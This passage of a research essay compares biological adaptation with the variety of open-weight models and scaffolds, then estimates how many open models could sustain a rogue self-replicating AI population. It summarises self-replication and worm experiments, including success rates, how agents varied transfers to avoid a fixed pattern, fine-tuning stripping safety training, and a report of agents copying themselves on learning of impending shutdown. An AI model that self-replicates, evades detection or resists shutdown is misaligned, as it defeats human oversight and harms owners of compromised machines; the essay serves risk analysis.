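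The variants survive in the sea partly because freshwater and marine fish interbreed where they meet. Their hybrids carry blocks of freshwater DNA back to the ocean. Selection there should gradually remove this DNA, but new hybrids keep replenishing it. *Rare jackpot individuals drive rapid adaptation in Threespine Stickleback* attributes much of the speed of adaptation to a few marine fish that carry unusually many of these variants. How fast the population in a new pond adapts may therefore depend on whether its colonists include one of those fish.

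Existing variation may not always need constant resupply. In *The maintenance of standing genetic variation*, Haenel, Guerard and colleagues (2021) studied variants that help stickleback live in acidic lakes, a rare habitat. At six places in the Atlantic, the variants' frequency in the sea was unrelated to how easily they could have arrived from acidic lakes. This would make sense if the variants do no harm in the sea while they are uncommon.

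Biologists still dispute how many of the lakes count as separate cases. If many lakes had received fish from just two lineages, their similarity would be weaker evidence of repeated evolution. *Reply to MacColl* (2026) rejects a two-lineage account, arguing that the family tree of the lake populations looks like a star, with each lake branching off separately.

### Resistance genes from other species

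Bacteria can also acquire resistance genes that none of their ancestors had. Many of these genes are on plasmids, small loops of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another on contact, sometimes across species. Greenspan and Kukan note that the 1943 experiment did not address this kind of transfer. Plasmid transfer is the closest biological parallel to the public store of models and scaffolds.

Vancomycin, an antibiotic in use since 1958, works by attaching to a building block of the bacterial cell wall. The most important form of resistance needs several genes that together make a substitute for that building block, so no single mutation could create it. Enterococci, a group of gut bacteria, had these genes by the late 1980s. In 2002, doctors in Michigan found them in *Staphylococcus aureus* from a patient who also carried resistant enterococci, the likely source. Researchers have since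 found genes of the same kind in permafrost about 30,000 years old.

Gene transfer gave *S. aureus* a complete, working resistance mechanism that it could hardly have evolved in time by itself. But vancomycin had been in use for more than 40 years before anyone saw this transfer happen, and the resistant strains it produces have remained rare. A gene can exist for thousands of years without reaching a population that would benefit from it.

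### What soft sweeps can and cannot prove

Biologists rarely have a specimen as old as the one from 1888, so they often try to infer the origin of a successful variant from the DNA around it. Messer and Petrov relied heavily on such patterns to argue that soft sweeps, in which several lines of descent survive the new pressure, are common. They calculated that in a typical hard sweep, the original version of a 10,000-letter stretch of DNA should be about 50 times as common as its most frequent altered copy, so two versions at similar frequencies suggest two origins. They also cited a scan of fruit fly genomes in which the 50 strongest signals of recent adaptation all looked like soft sweeps.

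In 2014, the population geneticist Jeffrey Jensen argued that the experimental evidence did not support soft sweeps, in which several copies of an existing variant spread together, as a general explanation for the patterns in human and fruit fly genomes. Soft sweeps from existing variation can happen only if the variant was fairly common beforehand, which is unlikely if it used to be harmful. Harris, Sackman and Jensen continued this argument in their 2018 criticism of high false-positive rates.

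Later work on HIV avoids part of the problem because researchers already know which mutations cause resistance. Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016), in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*, used 6,717 viral sequences from patients who began treatment between 1989 and 2013. Resistance came quickly under the weak early drugs and sweeps tended to be soft, while under better drugs it came slowly or never and sweeps tended to be hard. Williams and Pennings (2020), in *Drug Resistance Evolution in HIV in the Late 1990s*, found both kinds among 118 patients. In HIV at least, which kind occurs seems to depend on how many resistance mutations the population produces.

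None of this directly measures the role of standing variation. In one patient whom Messer and Petrov describe, all the sampled viruses had the same genetic sequence at a key position before treatment. Four weeks later, two different sequences for the same resistant protein were common. This is clearly a soft sweep, but both mutations could have existed in unsampled viruses before treatment or arisen during it. Existing variation can also produce a hard sweep, if only one copy of a variant leaves descendants. Jensen's objection therefore weakens the case for soft sweeps in flies and humans much more than the case for existing variants in blackgrass, where the plant from 1888 provides separate evidence.

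### Which populations had a useful variant ready

Most of these cases come from populations that survived, so they are a poor guide to how often populations survive. Farmers supplied blackgrass from fields where they already suspected resistance, and researchers cannot sequence stickleback from a pond where the fish died out. Comparisons within each case are more informative. They suggest that survival depends on the size of the population, how much the variant harmed its carriers before it became useful, and how many changes were needed to survive.

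Doubling the simulated blackgrass populations to 84,000 plants raised the share of runs in which existing mutations produced resistance from 25.5% to 40.3%. HIV provides more direct evidence that a population recovering from a countermeasure can also rebuild its stock of variants, if its own mutations supply them. When patients stop treatment, the virus returns to its old level in about four weeks. Pennings found that the risk of resistance when patients restart treatment rises with the length of the break, up to about 6% for breaks of 37 days or more. That is about the same as the risk from existing variants when a patient first starts treatment.

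Adaptation depends on a population's effective size, which is often much smaller than its head count. Pennings estimated an effective population of about 2,000 for the virus in an untreated patient, although the body contains vastly more virus particles, most of which never infect another cell.

How much a resistance mutation reduced fitness before the pressure began also made a large difference. The most common one in the blackgrass study does little or no harm without herbicide and may even help. Délye and colleagues found the same mutation in the plant from 1888, though they tested for no other. Two mutations that slow growth in other species were much rarer. Kersten and colleagues also cite a study of ryegrass fields without previous herbicide treatment, where about one plant in 10,000 was already resistant. A search through 70 million grain amaranth plants for new resistance mutations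 found none, which puts the mutation rate below roughly 1.4 in 100 million. If both figures applied to one species, the balance $n = Nu/s_d$ from the previous section would imply that resistance reduced fitness by less than about 0.014%. The comparison is rough, but it would be hard to explain so many resistant plants in untreated fields if resistance had greatly reduced fitness.

Existing variants also helped most when a single change was enough. Among 4,306 British patients who started three-drug treatment between 1996 and 2003, 13% had resistant virus after two years. In more than half of those, the virus resisted only one class of drug, and only 1% of all patients had virus that resisted three classes. One mutation could evidently let the virus grow despite two drugs that still worked. Resistance is very rare with some newer drug combinations, and Pennings suggests that no single mutation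 lets the virus grow under them.

Stickleback seem to be an exception to this, since they change at hundreds of places in the genome. They can adapt gradually because many marine stickleback already enter fresh water to breed, so the colonists can survive and reproduce while selection brings the variants together. The vancomycin genes are a different kind of exception, because a plasmid delivers all of them at once.

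The advantage of existing variation may not last when a population can survive without adapting immediately. Researchers at Michigan State University took 72 populations of *E. coli* with different amounts of starting diversity and moved them from glucose to an unfamiliar food. ScienceAlert reports that the more diverse populations were ahead after about 50 generations, but the difference vanished by generation 500 because new mutations spread and displaced the original variants.

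## How many really different open-weight models and scaffolds exist?

Hugging Face had about 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, each a folder of files uploaded under one name. Many hold a compressed or slightly retrained copy of somebody else's model, and many others hold models that cannot write text. The number of substantial model families that could drive an agent is closer to a few dozen. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen, is so dominant that by one measure there is only as much variety as there would be with two equally common families.

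### From three million uploads to a few dozen families

The August total comes from Hugging Face's summer report, which The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises. The total had risen from 2.43 million in seven months, or by about 2,500 repositories a day. By the end of November it had passed 3 million, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Most of these models are rarely used. In August, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5%, or about 44,000 repositories, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

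Even very popular models may be useless to an agent. Hugging Face sorts its models into about 50 tasks, and text generation is only one of them. Users and their programs downloaded a model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion times in seven months, but it turns sentences into lists of numbers, mostly for search, and can't write text. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) catalogued 1.86 million models and found that the most downloaded one detects explicit images and the one with the most direct descendants, FLUX.1-dev, generates images.

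Lists of notable language models are far shorter. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open models that take in and produce text. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index that also covers image models, listed 817 models from 270 organisations in early September 2026.

The list of 1,500 still includes many closely related models. The Qwen3 series alone has 66, in different sizes and versions. Lambert and Brand name 24 main developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Mistral. If all of a developer's models count as one family, 24 is a fair first estimate of the number of substantial families. There are also smaller ones.

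Counting developers can also overstate the variety, because some companies publish versions of other companies' models. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted models of this size but no original ones.

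Original models appear more slowly than derivatives. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable releases of all kinds over 29 days in June and July. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's estimate that users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, they would add between 5,200 and 6,100 in 29 days.

### Family trees built from labels

People who upload a derivative model can name its parent in a tag. Laufer and colleagues collected these tags for every public model on the site and used them to build many family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, contains the base model and 146 derivatives over five generations. The base model's 18 children are five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Some other lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

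The study then measured how similar relatives are. It took each model's metadata, such as its licence, task, languages and software library, and turned the text into a list of numbers that record how often each term appears, with extra weight for rare terms. For two models with lists $v_1$ and $v_2$, the similarity is

$$\frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert \, \lVert v_2 \rVert},$$

which is 0 if they have no terms in common and 1 if they have the same terms in the same proportions.

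Fine-tunes from the same tree were more similar than random pairs of models. But siblings (two fine-tunes of the same parent) were more similar to each other than to their parent, which random copying errors would not produce. If a parent has 20 labels and each child changes two at random, a child differs from its parent in two labels, and two children usually differ from each other in four. If all the children change the same two labels in the same way, they still differ from their parent in two but are identical to each other.

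Uploaders tend to make the same changes. Base models often list many languages, while their fine-tunes often list only English. Fine-tunes also tend to have shorter documentation, which is often auto-generated. The licence changed between parent and child in 15% of 320,065 pairs, usually to a more permissive one, and the stated task changed in 23% of cases.

Laufer and colleagues call these labels "genes", but they did not compare the models' weights or behaviour. Two siblings with identical labels may behave quite differently if one was trained to write code and the other to write poems. A changed licence makes no difference to how a model runs. Similar labels are therefore not evidence that siblings would survive or fail together under a countermeasure.

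Counting the trees also overstates the number of families. When an uploader doesn't name a derivative's parent, the derivative looks like an original model. Different sizes in one series also count as separate base models, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B belong to different trees although the same company made both.

### What a derivative changes

Whether a derivative adds useful variety depends on what its maker changed. Nearly all derivatives keep the base model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers.

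| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The values of the parameters, usually by small amounts | The architecture and most of what the base model learned |
| Adapter | A small extra file of corrections | The base model's own file, bit for bit |
| Merging | The values, which become a mixture of two or more models' values | The architecture |
| Distillation | The values of a "student" model, which trains on another model's answers | The student's architecture |
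| Quantization | The precision of the values, and therefore the size of the file | The architecture, the number of parameters and most of the behaviour |

Adapters are a cheap form of fine-tuning. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a model's weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. A site can therefore host thousands of adapters for one model, but an agent that uses any of them also needs the base model. The scanner in the earlier example, which recognised a model file by its fingerprint, would still find the base model's file on the disk unless the agent had combined it with the adapter and saved the result as a new file.

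The simplest kind of merge is a weighted average of two models' parameters,

$$W_{merged} = \alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight given to the first model. This works only if a parameter in one model does roughly the same job as the parameter in the same position in the other. That is usually true of two fine-tunes of the same base model and usually false of models that developers trained separately. Merging therefore mostly recombines variation within a family. Laufer and colleagues also found that merges are considerably rarer than other derivatives.

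Distillation can carry behaviour from one model family to another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the most downloaded models of its size, started from Qwen's weights but was trained to reason on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Two models from different families may therefore be more alike than their names suggest. Overlapping training data could have the same effect, and outsiders often can't check for it. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data.

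Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a small number of values, such as 16 when each is stored in four bits. If these values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are 0.133 apart, so rounding changes a parameter by at most 0.067. In practice, the software chooses a separate range for each small block of parameters, which makes the errors smaller. An 8-bit copy usually behaves almost exactly like the original, but copies at very low precision make noticeably more mistakes.

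Quantized (lower-precision) copies make up a substantial part of the models on Hugging Face. By August 2026 the site had 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and most GGUF files are quantized. That equals about 19% of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives in the summer report. Qwen itself had published only 54 of the GGUF versions. Developers also post their own quantized copies as separate repositories, such as the 8-bit Qwen4-35B-A3B-FP8 on Qwen's *Collections* page. Since May 2026, Hugging Face has offered a filter that hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies. It relies on uploaders' descriptions, so it can presumably miss a derivative with no stated parent.

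Quantized copies of a model differ in fingerprint and memory needs, and that variation can be useful, as in the scanner example. But even a thousand quantized copies of one model differ very little in the knowledge they contain or how they respond to input.

### How concentrated the families are

Lambert and Brand also measured which families people build on. They used the parent tags, but counted a derivative only if it had more than five lifetime downloads and its parent was on their list. They left out copies in GGUF and MLX, a similar format for Apple computers, because these are mostly re-uploads.

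Their figures show how quickly the leading family can change. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were built on Mistral's models. Meta's Llama led in the second half of 2024, peaking at 44% in August. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, when Llama had 11% and Google's Gemma had about 10%.

The effective number of families turns such shares into a single figure. It is the number of equally common families that would give the same concentration:

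$$N_{eff} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of family $i$. The sum in the denominator is the probability that two derivatives picked at random belong to the same family. For February 2026, the remaining 10% can be split evenly among five smaller families, which gives

$$0.69^2 + 0.11^2 + 0.10^2 + 5 \times 0.02^2 = 0.476 + 0.012 + 0.010 + 0.002 = 0.500,$$

so $N_{eff}$ is 2.0. The even split is an assumption, but it hardly matters. If one family had the whole 10%, the result would be 1.97, and if fifty families shared it, the result would be 2.01.

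February may have been unusually concentrated because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at 40% or more from May 2025 onwards, with Llama and Gemma at about 10% each. If Qwen had exactly 40% and ten other families split the rest equally, the effective number of families would be 5.1.

The stock of existing derivatives is more evenly spread across model families than the flow of new ones, because it includes derivatives uploaded when other families were more popular. Constellation Research quotes totals of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Qwen's total is 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. For these three developers alone, the effective number is 2.6, compared with 1.6 for the new derivatives of February 2026.

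This evenness is partly misleading. Only about 32,000 of Meta's derivatives come from Llama. Many of the others probably come from models that don't generate text, and Google's total probably includes derivatives of older models like these. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in more convenient forms. Many of its uploads are derived from Qwen models, so counting Unsloth as a separate family would understate Qwen's share.

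Even the total for Qwen depends on what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. 凤凰网 gives more than 170,000 for November, which fits the summer total and the daily growth since then. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. Comparisons between model families are meaningful only if they use the same definition for each family.

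Which models lead depends on the measure. Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion. DeepSeek also led in January 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Llama's share of traffic there was zero, although it was second in downloads.

| Measure | Largest shares | Effective number |
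|---|---|---|
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Llama 11%, Gemma 10% | 2.0 |
| Accumulated derivatives, August 2026, three developers only | Qwen 52%, Google 28%, Meta 20% | 2.6 |
| Accumulated downloads, March 2026 | Qwen 46%, Llama 23% | 3.5 to 3.7 |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek 31%, Xiaomi 27% | 3.8 to 5.9 |

The shares come from real counts, but the effective numbers in the last two rows are ranges because the list of smaller shares is incomplete. The OpenRouter range also assumes that no other developer had a larger share than Xiaomi.

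These measures don't show which models rogue agents would run. Someone who fine-tunes a small Qwen model to sort customer emails raises Qwen's share of derivatives, and an automated software test that downloads a model every hour raises that model's download count. A rogue agent would need a model that can copy itself and fit on the machines available, and only some of the models counted may meet both requirements.

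The effective number also matters more for estimating a rogue population's initial variety than for estimating what its agents could switch to. If the population grew from agents that many different people released, popular models would probably be common in it, and a low effective number would suggest that most of its members were related. But an agent searching the public store for a replacement can download a rare model as easily as a popular one of the same size, so the couple of dozen families that exist may matter more to it than how many derivatives each one has.

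### Scaffolds and the software they share

Scaffolds are harder to count because they have no central site where developers list which earlier program each one was based on. They range from finished agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands, to toolkits, such as LangGraph and CrewAI, that developers use to build their own.

Some of the best 2026 figures come from Hugging Face's records of coding agents that used its site directly. According to The AI Wire, Claude Code produced 67.8% of this traffic in April, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. Nearly a quarter of the July traffic came from scaffolds not yet named in the dataset.

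The effective number of scaffolds was at most 2.2 in April and 5.1 in July, because the sum of squared shares can't be smaller than the square of the largest share. These are rough figures for a narrow group, since most agents have no reason to visit a site for sharing models. The fall from 68% to 6% in one month could also reflect a few heavy users, or a change in how agents identify themselves, more than a change in what most developers prefer.

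Counting copies of an agent's code overstates variety, just as counting model repositories does. For example, the code for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became very popular in early 2026, is on GitHub, where anyone can make a personal copy of a project, called a fork. Many people fork a project only to suggest a small correction or keep a backup.

A fork starts as a copy of the original, bugs included. Its owner may then change the instructions, add tools or replace whole parts of the program. Adding a tool gives the agent a new ability but normally doesn't change the main loop, which sends text to the model, carries out the command it returns and sends back the result. Independent rewrites differ more from the original. ZeroClaw and PicoClaw imitate much of what OpenClaw does, but their developers wrote them in other programming languages, so they need not share bugs in OpenClaw's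 code. A flaw in the basic design might still affect all three.

Scaffolds that share no code often depend on the same underlying software. An agent that runs an open-weight model needs a runtime, also called an inference engine. Hugging Face's model page lists 16 applications for running models locally, including vLLM, llama.cpp, MLX LM, LM Studio, Ollama and Jan. There are fewer separate engines than applications, because LM Studio and Jan both use llama.cpp to run GGUF files, and Ollama uses llama.cpp's core library.

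Dependence on llama.cpp is probably growing. The number of repositories listing GGUF as their library rose by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while the number listing Transformers, Hugging Face's own library, rose by 16%. The AI Wire reports that llama.cpp can now run versions of models with up to about 2.8 trillion parameters, so it is no longer only a tool for small models.

These programs also connect to each other in fairly standard ways. Most inference engines accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced for its own models, so a scaffold can switch models by changing an address and a name in its settings. Many scaffolds connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024. These standards make models and scaffolds much easier to combine, and they also mean that otherwise unrelated agents share some code and conventions.

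If people choose models and scaffolds independently, multiplying the effective numbers of each gives a rough estimate of the effective number of combinations. With 2.0 model families and 5.1 scaffolds, the result is equivalent to about ten equally common combinations. This is only an illustration, since the two figures describe different groups of users in different months. The choices are also not independent. Claude Code, for example, uses Anthropic's closed models unless the user changes the settings.

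## How many of these models could keep a rogue population going?

No published experiment has shown an open-weight model keeping a rogue population going. Researchers have tested only a few dozen models for the ability to copy themselves, and about fifteen succeeded, mostly under easy conditions. The public store holds roughly three million repositories, so probably hundreds of models could copy themselves under those conditions.

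### What a viable agent has to do

RepliBench tests four abilities, and an agent with an open-weight model doesn't need one of them, extracting weights from a guarded server, because its weights are public. It still needs the other three to obtain computing power, install a working copy there and keep it running. The copy must then be able to do the same.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran RepliBench on seven leading models of the time. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models did well at tasks such as navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers they obtained access to and to keep that access. AISI also cautioned that a model that passes every individual test might still fail to complete the whole sequence.

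A population keeps up its numbers only if each agent leaves at least one working copy, on average, before somebody removes it. If an agent makes $m$ attempts in its lifetime and each succeeds with probability $q$, the average number of copies is

$$R = mq,$$

and the population grows only if $R$ is above 1. An agent that succeeds 6% of the time needs about 17 attempts, while one that succeeds 33% of the time needs about three.

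Time would allow far more attempts than that. In break-in tests at the non-profit Palisade Research, Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They cite a 2024 report in which companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, which is enough time for at least 240 attempts. There are probably far fewer suitable machines. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is likely to be finding servers that have both adequate graphics processors (GPUs) and security holes that current open models can exploit. If an agent can reach only ten such machines, a 33% success rate gives $R = 3.3$ and a 6% rate gives 0.6. Because $R$ depends on how many machines are within reach, the same model could be viable on one network and die out on another.

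### Models that copied themselves

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 models, nearly all open-weight releases from 2024. They gave each model access to another virtual machine on the same server and ten attempts to copy itself there. An attempt succeeded if both the copied model and its scaffold were running and answering requests.

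Eleven models succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Every model that succeeded averaged more than 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability. Eleven is probably an undercount, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

Air and colleagues set a harder task, since the agent also had to break into the target. They tested four open-weight models, all from the Qwen family.

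| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

With so few runs, only the gap between the top and bottom rows is clear. The 95% confidence interval is 0% to 13% for the worst model and 22% to 47% for the best, while the intervals for the middle two largely overlap. The 122-billion-parameter model also ran in Codex CLI while the others ran in Qwen Code CLI, so the table compares combinations of model and scaffold.

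The Qwen models also failed at different steps. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took control of nine targets but never found the model files it was supposed to copy. Qwen3.6-27B copied its weights in all 27 runs that reached that stage but did not get the copy running in 11 of them. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the break-in to transfers timing out or the agent filling its context window. A better scaffold might fix both problems, so a model that fails in one scaffold may still be viable in another.

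Success rates fell further along the chain, with copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeding in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. The copies had the same weights as the original, so the drop may be due to the different targets or to disorder left by earlier installations. The three-machine chain mentioned in the first section was a separate trial, which Qwen3.6-27B completed in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

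These percentages exclude refusals, which would matter in a real population because an agent that refuses to replicate leaves no copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target. Counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7% against that target and from 6% to 1.4% against the third. Air and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. A derivative may therefore be more viable than its otherwise nearly identical parent.

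### Tests on more realistic networks

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested only the break-in, but on more realistic servers. They built ten servers around each of 30 publicly known security holes in real software. Every server also ran one or three secure programs, so the agent had to work out which program was vulnerable. The agent received only the server's address and a set of common security tools.

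The weakest of the 19 models, some open and some closed, got into 10.7% of the servers, and the strongest got into 69.3%. For the strongest models, Luo and colleagues blame most failures on inadequate tools or poor use of them, which again suggests that better scaffolds would help. Their test ended once the agent controlled one server. They did not ask it to copy anything, and they note that real networks often have decoy servers and active defences.

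*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most sustained test so far, using the prototype worm from Toronto that Clark described. The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. Each run lasted seven days without human help. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and reached as many as seven generations.

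Single attempts were much less reliable than that. Clark gives success rates of about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying the agent, which multiply to about 37%. The worm did better over a week because different copies could retry a machine after an earlier one had failed, which is the advantage of a large $m$ in the formula.

Guan and colleagues used one unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. They argue that earlier evaluations underrated models of this size, which lacked information more than reasoning ability. Their scaffold supplied the missing information, such as the exact syntax for an attack. The worm also read published warnings and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public after the model's training had ended.

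However, the researchers had put a known type of weakness on every machine, and their scaffold included ready-made tools for the copying step. Many of the copies also could not have survived alone, because only machines with a suitable GPU ran the model, and copies on smaller devices sent their requests to one of those machines. If defenders had found and disconnected all the GPU machines, the remaining copies would have had no model to direct them.

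### Compressed models on cheaper machines

Quantization lets a model run on cheaper machines. The table applies the memory formula from the first section to models from these tests. The results cover only the weights, so a running model needs some extra memory.

| Model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
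| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |

The largest model needs several data-centre GPUs at 16 bits per parameter but would fit on one at 4 bits. Air and colleagues measured that model's 19% success rate using a compressed file of about 119 gigabytes, or roughly 8 bits per parameter. They ran each of the smaller models on one data-centre GPU, and note that these models are small enough for high-end consumer cards.

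Compression makes a model somewhat less capable, and even a small loss could matter in a long task. Suppose replication takes 50 steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all 50 in 61% of attempts. If compression lowered its reliability to 98% per step, its success rate would fall to 36%, and at 97% per step it would fall to 22%. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so the loss may be smaller. The figures are invented because these studies did not compare the same model's success at several precisions.

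A model that fits on a machine can still be of little use there. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a 768-megabyte, 4-bit version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model followed its three rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but it also switched on a garage light that was not on its list of devices. The test can't separate the effect of compression from that of the model's small size.

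Several weak machines can share a model that none of them could hold alone. Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which each cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. The researchers did the splitting themselves, according to 华尔街见闻. The model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At that speed, an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to make one copy would need about three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a population would take days to double.

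A large population of this kind would still have little computing power. The researchers calculated that a worm with two million such devices, the peak size of a real network of hijacked machines called Kimwolf, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. Together, those copies would have only as much computing power as about 40 high-end data-centre GPUs. Each copy would also depend on 15 devices. If each device had a 99% chance of staying online for a day, the chance of all 15 doing so would be only 86%, so the agents would need to keep replacing lost devices.

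Zhou and Freeman then tested spreading on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread a separate 8-billion-parameter model to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the fifth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed all the steps. The smaller ones could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. The earlier result, in which a 9-billion-parameter model handled eight of nine types of hardware, has the same limitation as the GLM-5.2 test, because that model was installing Llama 3.1 8B instead of itself.

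### Objections to the tests

Nolan quotes three complaints about the Anthropic experiments from Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system. The researchers launched the agents with their own software and told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Kurtzer concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged much of this. As Saxton notes, they call the results an upper bound because of the missing password and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

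The targets in the Palisade tests were also unusually easy. Each had one simple security hole, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that models are getting better at breaking in anyway. The results of Luo and colleagues partly support them, since models also got into servers running real software with known holes. But a server whose owner installs security updates promptly would not have had those holes.

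Researchers told the agents to spread, but this matters more for how a rogue population starts than for whether it lasts. A person could give the first agent the same instruction. In the three-machine Palisade trial, each agent passed the original prompt to its copy, so a single instruction was enough for the whole chain. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent working on another task learned that it was about to be shut down and copied itself without being asked. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations.

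Visible traffic is a more serious problem for an agent that has to survive for weeks. Moving 119 gigabytes within an hour takes an average of at least 264 megabits per second. Over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than 13 hours, although a 13.5-gigabyte file would take 90 minutes. A copied agent also starts new programs and keeps a GPU busy. Air and colleagues accept that defenders could detect all this, but reply that their agents used several transfer methods and left no fixed pattern, and that large model transfers are routine in companies that work with AI.

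That reply is plausible for an AI company's servers but much weaker for an accountant's office, where nobody normally downloads a language model. The experiments provide little evidence either way, because Air and colleagues' targets had no monitoring and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. Continuing to run under attack is therefore the ability with the least evidence behind it, and probably the most important one for this topic.

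### A rough count of viable models

The roughly fifteen models that have copied themselves are 11 from Pan and colleagues, three from Air and colleagues, and the unnamed model in the Toronto worm. They come from more than one family. For example, the 123-billion-parameter model in Pan and colleagues' test was made by Mistral, and Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate for a Qwen model in the same test.

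The previous section's list of about 1,500 prominent open language models allows a rough estimate that includes untested models. If 11 in 32 of them could copy themselves when given access to a machine, there would be about 500, or one for every 6,000 repositories in the public store. The true number could easily be half or double that, because Pan and colleagues did not choose their models at random and newer models are more capable. Fewer models would succeed if they also had to break into the machine, but probably more than a handful, since all 19 models that Luo and colleagues tested could break into some servers.

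Compressed copies of those 500 models would bring the number of usable files into the thousands without adding any families. The 500 would belong to at most a couple of dozen substantial families, and probably fewer, because some developers publish only small models. It is unknown how many of the models could sustain a population that people were trying to remove, and possibly none of the present ones could.

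The number of these models that can copy themselves is growing quickly, although nobody has tracked it directly. The gap in copying between the two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models could be chance, but the rise in successful break-ins from 36% to 81% is probably too large to be luck. Closed models, which Air and colleagues tested by having them install Qwen's weights, improved even faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% in seven months. Qwen3.6-27B had matched GPT-5.4's 33% by May 2026, two months after GPT-5.4's release, though the two models used different scaffolds.

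In October, Zhou and Freeman projected that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 in their simplified tests by the end of 2026, if small models kept improving at their historical rate. That would matter more than another large model reaching the same level, because a small model can run on the kind of machine it would infect.

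## Would a rogue population carry this variety or have to fetch it?

Even if hundreds of models in the public store can copy themselves, a rogue population that grew from one agent by exact copying would run only one of them, however large it became. Biologists call this a founder effect, in which a new population has only the variants its founders brought. Such a population could get a different model only from outside. If its agents started looking for one after a countermeasure arrived, they might not have enough time.

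### How many founders a varied population needs

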